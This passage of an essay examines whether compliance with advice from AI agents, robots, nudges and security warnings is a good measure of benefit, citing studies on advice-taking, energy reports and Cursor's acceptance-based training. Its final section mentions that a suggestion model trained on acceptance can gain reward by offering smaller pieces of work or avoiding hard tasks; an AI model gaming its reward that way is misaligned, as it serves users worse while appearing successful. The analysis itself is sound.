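The HeartSteps team has since decided that steps are the wrong target. *Digital Twins for Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs)* (Gazi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites newer evidence that whether people stay active depends more on how they feel about activity than on short bouts of it. The next version of HeartSteps will pair walking suggestions with something pleasant and use people's attitudes toward activity as the outcome. *Harnessing Causality in Reinforcement Learning With Bagged Decision Times* (2024) describes a simplified version of this plan, in which the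 reward is a person's daily commitment to being active, measured by survey.

Measuring commitment looks like an improvement, because commitment is closer to a lasting habit than the number of steps someone takes in the next half hour. But it brings back self-reports, which Fogg wanted to avoid, and a message might raise the survey score just by making people feel they ought to sound committed. The surveys are also a burden, and asking too often can drive people away. *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes an algorithm that decides when to ask about commitment as well as when to send a suggestion.

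### Who chose the goal, and what else happened?

The best-known criticism of the field comes from research on saving energy and water. *Sustainably Unpersuaded* (Brynjarsdóttir et al., 2012) argues that persuasive technology reduces sustainability to a simple number, such as a household's electricity use, and relies on a device to measure how well people are doing. Designers decide in advance what counts as good behavior, and users can only comply. A family that uses more heating because a grandparent is ill would appear to be failing. The paper recommends involving users in the design and helping them reflect on how they live. It also recommends looking beyond the individual, because some changes are outside a user's control, such as insulating a rented home.

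Health researchers can reasonably defend counting behavior change as success when users chose the goal themselves, as many of theirs did. Two of the smoking trials in Lehto and Oinas-Kukkonen's review enrolled only people who were willing to quit. In one of them, 20% of the treatment group repeatedly reported not smoking, compared with 7% of the control group, and this result doesn't seem to have wronged anyone. But the defense doesn't apply to five of the 39 health-robot studies, which dealt with members of the public who happened to be there and hadn't asked a robot for health advice.

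Researchers also need a simple number to tell whether an energy display saves any energy, because a design that leads to thoughtful reflection might not lower energy bills. The criticism is strongest when researchers measure nothing else.

In *Persuasive Backfiring* (2017), Stibe and Cugelman complain that researchers in the field rarely study or report negative outcomes, including backfires, in which an attempt to help has an unintended harmful effect. For example, Zhou, Fukuoka and colleagues write in *Evaluating Machine Learning–Based Automated Personalized Daily Step Goals* (2018) that there is growing evidence that a fixed daily step goal can discourage people and leave them no more active than before, or even less active. They tested goals that adapted to each person against a fixed goal of 10,000 steps a day in a ten-week trial with 64 people.

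Zhou and colleagues' approach shows that researchers can respond to backfiring while still using behavior as a measure. If a step goal makes people walk less, researchers can see this in the step counts, provided they look at individuals as well as the average. However, they can't tell from step counts whether someone who reaches the goal every day feels worse for it.

### Compliance, adherence and concordance in medicine

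In the 1970s, David Sackett and Brian Haynes helped make compliance a major topic in medical research. They defined it as the extent to which a patient's behavior coincides with medical advice. Critics objected that the word made the doctor sound like a commander and the patient like a soldier, and the field changed its vocabulary as a result.

In 1997 a working party of the Royal Pharmaceutical Society of Great Britain proposed replacing "compliance" with "concordance," meaning an agreement between patient and professional about whether, when and how to take a medicine. The World Health Organization chose "adherence" for its 2003 report *Adherence to Long-Term Therapies*. Its definition is close to the old one for compliance, except that the patient's behavior must correspond with "agreed recommendations."

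Concordance was the bigger change, because it describes a conversation between doctor and patient, not what the patient does afterward. If a truck driver explains that a drug would make them too drowsy to work, and the two decide against it, they have reached concordance even though the driver never takes the drug.

The measurements changed much less than the words. Researchers still count leftover pills, check pharmacy records and ask patients what they took. Electronic bottle caps now log each opening, which is more precise. The result is usually still the percentage of prescribed doses taken, often with 80% as the cutoff for good adherence. Some questionnaires cover how doctors and patients make decisions together, but a pill count leaves this out, so a patient who agreed to the treatment and one who was too intimidated to object get the same score if they take the same share of their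 doses.

The older term "compliance" fits some of the new technology better. Xu and colleagues describe a robot that contacted an older person's caregivers over Skype when the person missed a dose. The review classifies this as social support, but someone who had skipped the dose on purpose because the tablets made them dizzy might have felt that the robot was reporting them.

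## When is following an agent's advice the right response?

Following an agent's advice is the right response when the advice is right, but even a good agent is sometimes wrong. A compliance rate includes both the good and the bad advice that people follow, so it can rise while their decisions get worse.

A smoker can be sure that advice to quit is good, but someone using an AI adviser doesn't know beforehand whether its suggestion about an X-ray or a suspicious email is correct. Experiments on advice therefore mostly use cases where the researchers know the answer and the participants don't.

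### Compliance and reliance with alarms

Automation researchers, following Joachim Meyer's 2001 work, distinguish two ways of depending on an alarm. Compliance means acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance means not acting when it is silent. Leaving a building when the smoke detector goes off is compliance, and staying in bed because it hasn't gone off is reliance.

Different faults damage compliance, which means acting on an alarm, and reliance, which means trusting that silence is safe. If a smoke detector goes off whenever someone makes toast, people learn to ignore it, but they may still sleep well because it has never missed a fire. If it stays silent through a real fire, they have reason to start checking the kitchen themselves, though they would probably still leave if it went off.

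An AI adviser usually gives an answer in every case, so its "no" corresponds to an alarm staying silent. Suppose a program reads 100 X-rays and flags 10 as suspicious. A doctor who accepts the 90 clear results and ignores all 10 warnings has agreed with the program 90% of the time, even though the warnings had no effect.

Recent studies tend to use both words more loosely, for following advice of any kind. Some also treat compliance as a sign of trust, which is risky. In *Comparing Psychometric and Behavioral Predictors of Compliance During Human-AI Interactions*, Gurney, Pynadath and Wang (2023) reanalyzed three experiments in which a robot made recommendations. In two of them, a questionnaire on people's disposition to trust did not help predict compliance, and in the third, the more trusting people complied less. Whether someone followed the robot's first recommendation was a better predictor.

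### Three measures of following advice

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Final decisions that match the advice ÷ all decisions |
| Switch fraction | Answers changed to match the advice ÷ first answers that differed from it |
| Weight of advice | (Final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer) |

For the last two, people must answer before they see the advice. Weight of advice is for numerical answers. If a buyer thinks a car is worth $8,000, the agent says $10,000 and the buyer settles on $9,000, the weight is 1,000 / 2,000, or 0.5. A weight of 0 means the buyer ignored the advice, and 1 means the buyer adopted it completely.

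None of these formulas includes the right answer. The agreement rate goes up when people accept more wrong answers, and also when the agent tells them what they already thought. The acceptance rate for code suggestions has the same weakness. The switch fraction leaves out cases where people already agreed with the agent, but it counts dropping a right answer the same as correcting a wrong one. If the car is really worth $8,200, the buyer with a weight of 0.5 has gone from $200 off to $800 off, and a buyer with a weight of 1 would be $1,800 off.

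### Four possible outcomes

To find out whether people follow the right advice, researchers can sort decisions into four cells. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, use this version, which they credit to Schoeffer and colleagues:

| | Agent is right | Agent is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| User follows | Correct adherence | Detrimental adherence |
| User overrides | Detrimental override | Corrective override |

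The top row gives the compliance rate. In a yes/no task, accuracy is correct adherence plus corrective override, because someone who rejects a wrong "yes" ends up with the right "no."

Suppose an agent advises on 100 yes/no cases and is right in 80. Two interfaces, X and Y, present the same advice differently.

| | Interface X | Interface Y |
|---|---|---|
| Correct adherence | 76 | 72 |
| Detrimental adherence | 14 | 4 |
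| Corrective override | 6 | 16 |
| Detrimental override | 4 | 8 |
| **Compliance** | **90%** | **76%** |
| **Accuracy** | **82%** | **88%** |

People make better decisions with Y, though a team that measured only compliance would choose X. With Y, people catch 16 of the agent's 20 mistakes instead of 6, but they also reject four more right answers. Y is therefore the better interface unless rejecting a right answer does more than two and a half times as much harm as accepting a wrong one.

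Accuracy can also be misleading. Suppose users can't tell good advice from bad and follow a fixed share *f* of it. If the agent is right with probability *p*, their accuracy is *pf* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*). With an agent that is right 80% of the time, following half the advice gives 50% accuracy and following 90% gives 74%. Each extra 10 points of compliance adds 6 points of accuracy, although the users' judgment hasn't improved. Mishra and colleagues, again following Schoeffer and colleagues, call this the blind-adherence paradox.

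### More information about a used car

Mishra and colleagues found that people followed an AI model's advice almost blindly in an experiment with 240 participants who had experience buying or evaluating used cars. Each participant decided whether the asking prices in 16 real listings were reasonable or too high, and the model gave an assessment of each price. The researchers chose the listings so that the model was right 75% of the time, according to three car experts.

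Some participants saw only the overall verdict. Others also saw two separate verdicts (one based on the photos and one on the technical details), a written explanation, or both. The figures are percentages of all decisions.

| Display | Correct adherence | Detrimental adherence | Corrective override | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 50.8 | 14.1 | 10.9 | 61.8 |
| With separate verdicts | 54.1 | 15.9 | 9.1 | 63.1 |
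| With explanation | 53.9 | 15.0 | 10.0 | 63.9 |
| With both | 58.0 | 16.1 | 8.9 | 66.9 |

Compliance rose from about 65% with the plainest display to 74% with the fullest, and accuracy rose by 5.1 points. By the formula above, extra blind following would produce about 4.6 of those points. Participants also caught 35% of the model's mistakes with the fullest display, compared with 44% with the plainest. The evidence for this drop is weaker, because the model was wrong in only a quarter of the cases and the overall difference between the four displays on those cases was not statistically significant.

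All four groups scored below the 75% they would have reached by always following the model. When participants overrode the model, they were wrong about twice as often as they were right. Telling them to be more skeptical would therefore have lowered their scores, unless they also got better at choosing which advice to reject.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and combine experiments from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, people with AI outperformed people alone by about half a standard deviation. But in the comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did about a third of a standard deviation worse than the better of the two working alone. A study that compares advised people only with unadvised people can miss this shortfall.

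### Showing how confident the agent is

Showing people when an agent is likely to be wrong can help them choose which advice to reject. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) tested this with 272 people in the United States, who judged from short profiles whether each of 40 individuals earned more or less than $80,000 a year. The agent was right about 32 of the 40. One group worked without the agent, and the other four saw its answers with different information about how reliable those answers were.

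| What participants saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No agent | 78.0% |
| Agent's answer only | 79.0% |
| Answer, plus a statement that the agent is right 80% of the time | 79.6% |
| Answer, plus the agent's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| Answer, plus the agent's accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

Telling people that the agent was right 80% of the time increased compliance, but their accuracy was not significantly better than without an agent. An overall accuracy figure doesn't help people decide which answers to reject. Confidence varies from case to case, and the groups that saw case-by-case information did significantly better than people working alone.

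The researchers chose the agent's eight wrong answers so that half had low confidence and half had misleadingly high confidence. Showing people the agent's confidence, rather than only its answer, lowered their odds of following the low-confidence wrong answers by about 40% and nearly tripled their odds of following the high-confidence ones. Showing the accuracy figures for similar people had the same two effects.

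Across the eight wrong answers, these effects roughly canceled out, while people followed the right answers more often. Unlike most of the gain in the car experiment, this is a real improvement in judgment. But the result depends on the even split the researchers chose. If an agent is usually confident when it makes a mistake, showing its confidence could do more harm than good.

### When several advisers agree

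People also treat agreement between advisers as a sign that the advice is right. In the car experiment, showing the separate verdicts changed people's decisions only when the photo verdict and the technical verdict agreed. People then followed correct advice more often (80% compared with 71%) but caught fewer mistakes (25% compared with 37.5%). Agreement was not evidence of accuracy here, because the researchers had made the model equally accurate whether or not the verdicts agreed. Both verdicts also came from the same model, so they were not fully independent.

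Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, studied a case where agreement was informative. Their 348 participants in Japan predicted people's incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, or whether speed daters would want to meet again. They answered once, saw advice from one, three or five AI models, and answered again. Each model was right 70% of the time, while participants' first answers were right about 64% of the time.

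In two of the three tasks, people were more accurate with advice from three models than with advice from one. In the income task, for example, accuracy was 73.7% with three models and 70.6% with one. Advice from five models did not improve accuracy significantly over advice from one, and when the five split three to two, people were no more accurate than they had been on their own.

In the income task with three models, people switched answers more often when the models were unanimous, whether the advice was right or wrong. When people's first answer was wrong and the models unanimously gave the right one, they switched 90% of the time, compared with 46% when the models were split two to one. When their first answer was right and the models were unanimously wrong, they kept it 21% of the time, compared with 60% for a split. The 84% switch fraction for unanimous advice counts both corrections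 and new mistakes.

Following unanimous advice still made sense in this experiment, because unanimous models were usually right. People were drawn to agreement in both experiments, although it was useful evidence in only one of them. Tsuchiya and Baba point out that this tendency makes people easier to steer, since anyone can create an artificial majority by running many copies of an AI.

They also gave some of the models faces, names and a conversational tone. This had no significant effect on accuracy or on how often people followed the advice. In the bank study, people agreed more often when the chatbot was humanlike. The results may differ because the bank's customers were deciding whether to do a favor, while these participants were trying to get an answer right.

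### Giving less advice, or none

If people can't tell good advice from bad, a system can instead show advice only where it is likely to help. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026) report in *Should I Stay or Should I Show?* that always showing people a model's answer lowered their accuracy at spotting fraudulent emails from about 79% to 76% in existing data. They built a system that estimates how much the advice would reduce a person's chance of error in each case, and shows it only where the expected benefit is large enough.

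They tested the system against letting people ask for advice themselves, in two studies with 545 people. When people labeled noisy images, their accuracy was 80% if the system chose when to give advice and 77% if they asked for it themselves. In the email task, people followed 96% of the advice they asked for and 85% of the advice they didn't ask for, but their accuracy was about the same, at 83% and 82%.

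In this case, accuracy would have risen from 82% to 85% if everyone had followed the email advice whenever the system showed it. Low compliance can therefore be a problem too, and researchers need the four cells to tell whether users comply too much or too little.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) proposes doing without advice. A person and an AI answer separately, and if they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. If each person is right with probability *h*, the AI is right with probability *a*, and their errors are independent, the method's accuracy is *ha* + *h*²(1 − *a*) + (1 − *h*)*ah*. The three terms cover the cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where only the first person is right, and where only the AI is right. If people are right 70% of the time and the AI 80%,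 the method is right 82.6% of the time, more often than either alone.

Berger and colleagues applied the method to 10 existing datasets with over 41,000 human decisions, on subjects such as skin cancer and deepfakes. In all 10, it was more accurate than giving people advice, by about 4.5 percentage points overall. When advised people disagreed with an AI that was right, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time. The tie-breakers, who had no first answer to defend, sided with the AI in 71% of such cases.

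When the AI was wrong, the tie-breakers rejected its answer only 47% of the time, while advised people who had started with the right answer kept it 80% of the time. The method still did better overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases.

However, the comparison was somewhat unfair to advice because the method needed a second person in about a fifth to a half of cases, while the advised people had to decide alone. Some of the gain may therefore come from the extra person. Berger and colleagues also calculated the results from old data rather than having people use the method. The method could suit a hospital with two radiologists, but is less practical for someone at home wondering whether an email is a scam.

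### What the four cells leave out

The four cells apply only when somebody knows the right answer. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied a decision with no known right answer. They asked 400 employees in South Korea to divide a hypothetical pension balance among 11 investment products. Each participant then saw one of two AI-generated portfolios, assigned at random, and could revise their choices. One portfolio was aggressive and the other cautious, although the researchers had generated both from the same product information.

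After seeing the advice, 81% of participants changed their portfolio. Those who did had an average weight of advice of 0.51, meaning they made about half of the recommended move. About 37% of the difference between the two recommendations carried over into people's final portfolios. Those who saw the aggressive recommendation ended up with an expected return 1.2 percentage points higher and volatility 2.1 points higher. The Sharpe ratio, which measures the extra return an investor gets for each unit of risk, showed no detectable difference.

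Neither group can be judged right or wrong, because the best portfolio depends on how much risk a person is willing to take for a larger pension. But random assignment means the two groups should have started with about the same appetite for risk, and they still took different amounts of it because they saw different recommendations. A high weight of advice in this setting might mean that people learned something useful, or that they let the AI choose their level of risk.

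Researchers can still check the factual beliefs behind such a choice. In this experiment, 27% of participants thought their own portfolio had both a higher expected return and lower risk than the recommendation, but this was true for only 3%. Participants who wrongly believed this moved less toward the advice. Choi and colleagues asked about these beliefs after the decision, so some participants may have been justifying their choice. An adviser could correct this kind of mistake and still let the user decide how much risk to take.

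Even when there is a known right answer, the four cells record what people decided but not how they decided. When a program reads an X-ray correctly, a doctor's agreement counts as correct adherence whether the doctor studied the image or copied the answer without looking. The difference only becomes visible when the program is wrong. Similarly, the people who followed the evacuation robot would have looked sensible if it had been working. Researchers can test for this by including enough cases where the agent is wrong, or by asking people to decide without the agent.

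Deferring is sometimes reasonable, for example when the agent is much more accurate than the user and the user only needs an answer. But many organizations keep a person in the process to catch the agent's mistakes, and a person who copies every answer can't do that job, even if most of the answers are right.

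## Does more compliance mean more benefit to the user?

More compliance means more benefit only if the additional users who comply are better off for it. A rising compliance rate doesn't show whether they are, and sometimes these users had the best reasons to refuse.

Suppose a phone company's chatbot suggests a new plan to 1,000 customers. Switching would save 600 of them $10 a month each, but it would cost the other 400 an extra $10 a month each because the new plan charges more for calls abroad. The company tries three versions of the chatbot. The first describes the plan plainly. The second adds pressure with a countdown timer and a message that most customers have already switched. The third instead asks whether the customer often calls abroad and explains how that would affect the bill.

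| Version | Gainers who switch | Losers who switch | Compliance | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain description | 480 of 600 (80%) | 80 of 400 (20%) | 56% | 4,000 |
| Added pressure | 540 of 600 (90%) | 280 of 400 (70%) | 82% | 2,600 |
| Question about calls abroad | 540 of 600 (90%) | 20 of 400 (5%) | 56% | 5,200 |

The version with pressure has by far the highest compliance, but it leaves customers as a group 1,400 units worse off than the plain description does. The question about calls abroad produces 30% more benefit than the plain description, but a test that counted only compliance would show no difference between these two versions.

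The harm comes from the 260 customers who switch only because of the pressure. Sixty of them gain a total of 600 units and 200 lose a total of 2,000, so on average they lose about 5.4 units each. Among all the customers who switch under pressure, however, the average is still a gain of about 3.2 units, and two-thirds are better off. If the company surveyed this whole group, the results would probably be favorable.

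In a real study, researchers don't know which customers switched only because of the timer. They can estimate the average benefit for that group if they assign customers to versions at random and measure the benefit for everyone, including those who refuse. They then divide the difference in average benefit between the versions by the difference in compliance. In this example, the result is (2.6 − 4.0) / (0.82 − 0.56), or about −5.4.

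This calculation assumes that the pressure deters no one who would otherwise have said yes, and that it affects people only by changing their answer. Countdown timers are annoying, so the second assumption may well be wrong. If the irritation reduces every customer's benefit by 1 unit, including the 180 who still refuse, the net benefit drops to 1,600.

The effect of the pressure also depends on how much a user loses by mistakenly saying yes. If that loss were 2 units instead of 10, the pressure would raise the net benefit from 4,640 to 4,840. At 3 units, it would leave the net benefit unchanged. Pushing people can therefore do good on balance when those who should have refused lose little by saying yes.

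### Better offers or more pressure

The phone company could also raise compliance by dropping the charge for calls abroad, so that the 400 would have nothing to lose. But this would cost the company money every month, while the timer takes one programmer an afternoon. A team with a compliance target will probably choose the cheaper method, as with the shrunken "no thanks" button.

Another easy way to increase compliance is to make the offer look better than it is. *Measuring the Welfare Effects of Residential Energy Efficiency Programs* (Allcott and Greenstone, 2017) evaluated two programs that subsidized home improvements such as insulation and new heating systems. On average, households saved only 68% as much energy as the programs had predicted. The predictions may have been honest mistakes, but a household that would not have signed up if they had been accurate could have lost money.

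The economics paper *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) examines how an employer should handle this problem when only some of a worker's tasks can be measured. One of its examples is the argument over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity and creative thinking. One teacher in South Carolina had given students answers to the state tests. The countdown timer is closer to this cheating than to neglect, because it raises compliance while doing harm of its own.

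In the simplest version of the model, a worker divides effort between a measured task and an unmeasured one. An extra hour is worth *B*₁ to the employer on the measured task and *B*₂ on the unmeasured one. If the tasks compete for the worker's time, each extra hour that a bonus draws into the measured task takes *k* hours away from the other, so its net value is *B*₁ − *kB*₂. This is also the best rate for the bonus if the employer can measure the first task perfectly. If the measure is noisy and the worker dislikes risk, the best rate is closer to zero.

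At the phone company, an extra hour spent on the chatbot's prompts might be worth 4 units to customers but take half an hour away from improving the plan, which is worth 10 units an hour to them. Customers would lose 1 unit overall (4 − 5 = −1), so a company that cared about them shouldn't pay any bonus for compliance, however accurately it can count the people who say yes.

Holmstrom and Milgrom reach a similar result for home repairs. If a homeowner pays extra for finishing on time, the contractor may hurry and neglect the details, so a fixed fee can be better. This assumes the contractor will do some careful work without a bonus, which seems fair to assume of most designers too. Employers can also restrict what workers do instead of paying them to do the right thing. A company that banned countdown timers could keep its compliance target with less risk, because the team would have to look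 for better plans to offer in order to meet it.

Compliance is a reasonable proxy for benefit when the people who could still be persuaded to comply would gain on average, and when designers can't easily raise the compliance rate without helping anyone. Reminders for smokers who have signed up to quit meet these conditions fairly well. The bank's feedback request doesn't, since even the customers who happily agreed got little out of it. A design can also stop meeting the conditions over time, because once a team has made the easy improvements to an offer, pressuring users may be the only easy way left to raise the rate.

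### What people would pay to keep a nudge

Some of the best measurements of benefit come from economists who study nudges. A nudge changes the way people see a choice without removing any options or changing the prices much. *The Welfare Effects of Nudges* (Allcott and Kessler, 2019) studied one of the best-known nudges, the home energy report. The report is a one-page letter that compares a household's energy use with its neighbors' and gives tips for saving energy.

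According to J-PAL's summary of the study, *The Welfare Effects of Behavioral Energy Conservation in the United States*, a gas company in New York State sent up to four reports to each of about 10,000 households over the winter of 2014–15, while a similar number of households got none. The last report came with a survey that offered a series of choices between money and another winter of reports, such as a $10 check or a $9 check plus four more reports. A household that chose the reports in that case valued them at $1 or more. Households could also show that they would pay to avoid the reports. Their answers determined which households got checks and which got more reports.

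On average, households would pay about $2.80 for a second winter of reports. But 34% preferred not to get them even for free, and some would have paid to avoid them. Reminding people in the survey that the reports compared them with their neighbors lowered the average by $0.69. Heavy energy users were more likely to say the reports made them feel pressured or guilty.

Evaluations of such programs usually compare the value of the energy saved with the cost of sending the reports. They leave out what households give up to save the energy, such as warmth, money for insulation and time spent adjusting thermostats. Allcott and Kessler estimated these losses at about $2.10 per household, based on the gap between what households saved on energy and what they would pay for the reports.

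After Allcott and Kessler counted these costs, the program still had a net benefit, but of only $0.77 per household, including the effects on the gas company and the environment. Leaving the costs out would have given $2.87, about 3.7 times as much. They estimate that the usual method could overstate the gains from all home energy report programs started by January 2017 by $620 million. The fall in energy use correctly indicated that the program was worthwhile, but it was a poor measure of the size of the benefit.

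Two nudges can change behavior by the same amount, yet one can leave people much better off and the other much worse off, as Allcott and Kessler (2016) explain in an earlier version of the paper. A household that learns from a letter that its heating has been wasting gas saves money and gives up little. If the letter instead makes people ashamed of a warm living room, they may cut their gas use just as much, but they lose warmth they were happy to pay for and feel bad as well. Allcott and Kessler credit the economist Edward Glaeser with the idea that many nudges are emotional taxes, which hurt people without raising revenue.

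A 2012 study by DellaVigna, List and Malmendier concluded that door-to-door fundraising can leave people worse off overall even when it raises money for charity, because some people give only under social pressure. The charity would see a high compliance rate but not that people were worse off.

Willingness to pay is a good measure of benefit only if people know what is good for them. Someone who has received energy reports for a winter plausibly does, but a gambler who would gladly pay for another hour at the slot machine is much less likely to. Researchers can instead ask people later whether they are glad they complied, though hindsight can mislead them too.

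### When labels influence the wrong people

*When Do "Nudges" Increase Welfare?* (Allcott, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) uses health warnings on sugary drinks to show that an average effect in the right direction can hide a loss. Suppose some people drink too much soda because they never think about their health, and they ignore the warning for the same reason. Others are already careful, and the warning scares them out of an occasional soda they would have enjoyed without much harm. Sales fall, so the label looks like a success, but nobody is better off.

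In their model, a buyer overvalues a product by an amount γ, and a label changes what the buyer is willing to pay by an amount τ. The mistake that remains is γ + τ. Large mistakes do disproportionate harm, so the model squares them, and the average of (γ + τ)² equals:

(mean of γ + mean of τ)² + variance of γ + variance of τ + 2 × covariance of γ and τ

The first term shrinks when a label pushes the average buyer in the right direction. But labels affect some people more than others, and this variation, the variance of τ, adds to the harm. A label can offset this by most affecting the people who make the largest mistakes, which makes the covariance negative.

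Allcott and colleagues tested fuel economy labels in an online experiment in which people chose between hypothetical leases on two kinds of car. On average, the labels moved people in the right direction, reducing what they would pay for the less efficient car by $59 a year. If the labels had affected everyone equally, their benefit would have been $4.36 per car per year, counting both buyers' mistakes and pollution. But they affected some people more than others, which reduced the benefit by $4.43, slightly more than the entire gain.

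In a second experiment, people chose between sugary and sugar-free drinks, and about a fifth of them received a drink they had chosen. A graphic health warning reduced demand for sugary drinks more than a plain nutrition label did. But its effect was almost three times smaller on people who said they definitely drank more sugary drinks than they should. Participants said they would pay about $1 to keep the graphic warning off a 12-pack and $2 to have the nutrition label.

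The graphic warning would rank first for behavior change, but the nutrition label would for benefit. This ranking is tentative because payments for labels were hypothetical and most differences between labels were not statistically significant.

The cost of changing behavior isn't a reliable guide to benefit either. *The Value of Behavioral Policies* (List, Rodemeier and colleagues, 2026) compared nudges with taxes and subsidies, using 1,289 estimates from 610 studies of cigarettes, alcohol, flu shots, electricity and water. Nudges changed behavior more cheaply in all five markets, but at full scale, taxes or subsidies did more good in every market except cigarettes. For energy, the best tax produced about seven times the total benefit of the best nudge. The main calculations assume that nudges correct people's mistakes, and therefore that the additional people who comply benefit. List and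 colleagues report that the rankings stay the same under other assumptions.

### Browser security warnings

Compliance is easier to defend as a goal when people can't judge a danger themselves and lose little by being too careful. Browser security warnings are a good example. A browser shows one when it can't make a secure connection to a website. Sometimes the cause is an attacker on the network who wants to read or alter what the user sends, as allegedly happened to Facebook users in Syria. Often the website's owner has set something up wrong.

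Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues aimed to get fewer people to click through Chrome's SSL warning (*Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning*). For a later redesign, Felt, Ainslie and colleagues ranked comprehension above adherence (*Improving SSL Warnings*, 2015). They wanted people to understand the danger or, if that failed, to turn back anyway.

The first goal did fail. The researchers rewrote the warning in simpler language and compared it with four existing warnings in short surveys with 7,537 responses. One question asked whether ignoring the warning might give your computer malware or let a hacker read your email. With the new text, 49% correctly chose the email answer, which was better than the 38% for Chrome's old text but no better than guessing. When asked what information was at risk on Facebook or a bank's website, most people chose everything on the list, including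 documents on their own computer.

Getting people to turn back was much easier. The new warning design made the safe choice a bright blue button and hid the link to the website behind the word "Advanced." Felt and colleagues tested four versions on people using pre-release copies of Chrome.

| Warning | Share of warnings followed |
|---|---|
| Old text, old design | 30.9% |
| New text, old design | 32.1% |
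| New text, new design in gray | 58.3% |
| New text, new design in yellow | 53.3% |

Almost all of the improvement came from the design. After Google released the gray version, adherence among ordinary users rose from 37% to 62%. It was still 61% several months later, so novelty can't explain much of the increase.

The additional-complier test can help decide whether it is good enough for people to turn back without understanding why. Let *q* be the chance that a warning is about a real attack, *H* the harm that turning back prevents, and *c* the cost of giving up a website that was safe. An additional complier gains on average if:

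*qH* > (1 − *q*)*c*

If a real attack would take 10 hours to clear up and giving up a safe website loses the user a minute, heeding warnings saves time on average as long as more than about one in 600 is real.

Felt and colleagues didn't know *q*. They couldn't tell real attacks from false alarms, so they couldn't tell whether people turned back more often when the attack was real. Of the four cells used to judge advice, they had only the total for the top row. Wanner (2015), in a post also called *Improving SSL Warnings*, notes that only a very small fraction of SSL errors are actual attacks.

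The benefit of complying also differs from person to person. A dissident who ignores a warning about a real attack could go to prison, so turning back makes sense even if almost every warning is false. A traveler gains nothing by obeying a warning triggered by a hotel's Wi-Fi login page.

The redesign still seems justified for most people, because turning back by mistake usually does little harm and anyone who is sure can still proceed. The argument is weaker if people can't find the link to proceed. Felt and colleagues worried that some users might think they had no way to continue, or might switch to another browser, but they could only check Chrome's help center for complaints. Mozilla's *Designing Better Security Warnings* lists keeping such users as a goal of a later redesign of Firefox's warnings. Browser makers can also reduce false alarms, which makes the remaining warnings more worth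 obeying.

### When ignoring advice is reasonable

*So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (Herley, 2009) argues that users are right to ignore most security advice, because following it would burden them more than the attacks do. Advice that reduces the yearly chance of a harm *H* by Δ*p* is worth following only if the effort it takes each year is less than Δ*p* × *H*. Suppose 1% of users fall victim to an attack each year and each victim spends 10 hours recovering. That averages 6 minutes a year per user, or about one second a day. Advice that took two seconds a day to follow would waste more time than it saved, even if it stopped the attack completely.

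Herley makes the same calculation for phishing, in which a fake website steals people's passwords. With US losses estimated at $60 million a year and 180 million adults online, the average loss was 33 cents per person. At the minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, a worker earned that in under three minutes. If the average user spent longer than that each year checking web addresses, the time would be worth more than the money it protected, and banks covered most of the losses anyway.

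Herley goes further on browser warnings and reports finding no evidence that one had ever saved anyone from harm. This claim is less persuasive. Herley also points out that attackers avoided setting off warnings, which suggests that the warnings prevented some attacks without anyone having to obey them. Felt and colleagues later cited real attacks on Google and GitHub users that did set off warnings.

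*Dancing Pigs or Externalities?* (Redmiles, Mazurek and Dickerson, 2018) tested the broader argument with real money. The researchers invited 150 people to use an imitation bank account that held up to $5. Every evening, a script ran that might "hack" the account and empty it, and the researchers told participants exactly how likely this was. Participants could protect themselves with two-factor authentication, which required typing a code from their phone at every login.

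The value of this protection varied widely. For someone who had $5 in the account and faced a 1% risk of losing it, codes that worked half the time saved an average of 2.5 cents on the first evening. When the risk was 50% and the codes worked 90% of the time, they saved an average of $2.25.

After counting the value of people's time, Redmiles and colleagues found that slightly more than half of participants' decisions were right financially, and that people chose better when the risk was higher. Participants also tended to stick with their first choice. Users were therefore less rational than Herley suggests, but they did not ignore the risks.

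Redmiles and colleagues then used their data to estimate that, across a whole population, urging everyone to use the codes could cost more than it saved, while urging only people at high risk, or those who can log in quickly, could produce a gain. They recommend advising people on their personal risks and leaving the decision to them. A security team that took this advice should expect many low-risk users to refuse the codes, and shouldn't count those refusals as failures.

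## What happens when accepted suggestions become the training reward?

A system trained on accepted suggestions gets better at making suggestions that people accept. Some of the improvement is real, but the system can also earn more reward by offering smaller pieces of work or by avoiding hard tasks.

HeartSteps also used behavior as a reward, but it counted steps, which have some value of their own. In code editors, acceptance itself can be the reward used to train the model that makes suggestions. Programmers accept or ignore suggestions all day, so the companies that make these tools have far more data on compliance than any robot lab could collect.

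### How Cursor trains on the Tab key

Cursor is a code editor that predicts a programmer's next change and shows it on the screen, where the programmer can accept it by pressing Tab. The model behind it handles over 400 million requests a day, and in 2025 Cursor was training it on users' responses, using a method Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. The method is unusual because published work on code completion mostly rewards a model for matching existing reference code, according to the research survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026).

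In Cursor's simplified example, the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the average reward for showing a suggestion is:

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

This is positive only when *p* is above 25%, so a model that maximizes its reward shows no suggestion when *p* is lower. Different rewards would change the threshold, for example to 10% with rewards of 0.9 and −0.1.

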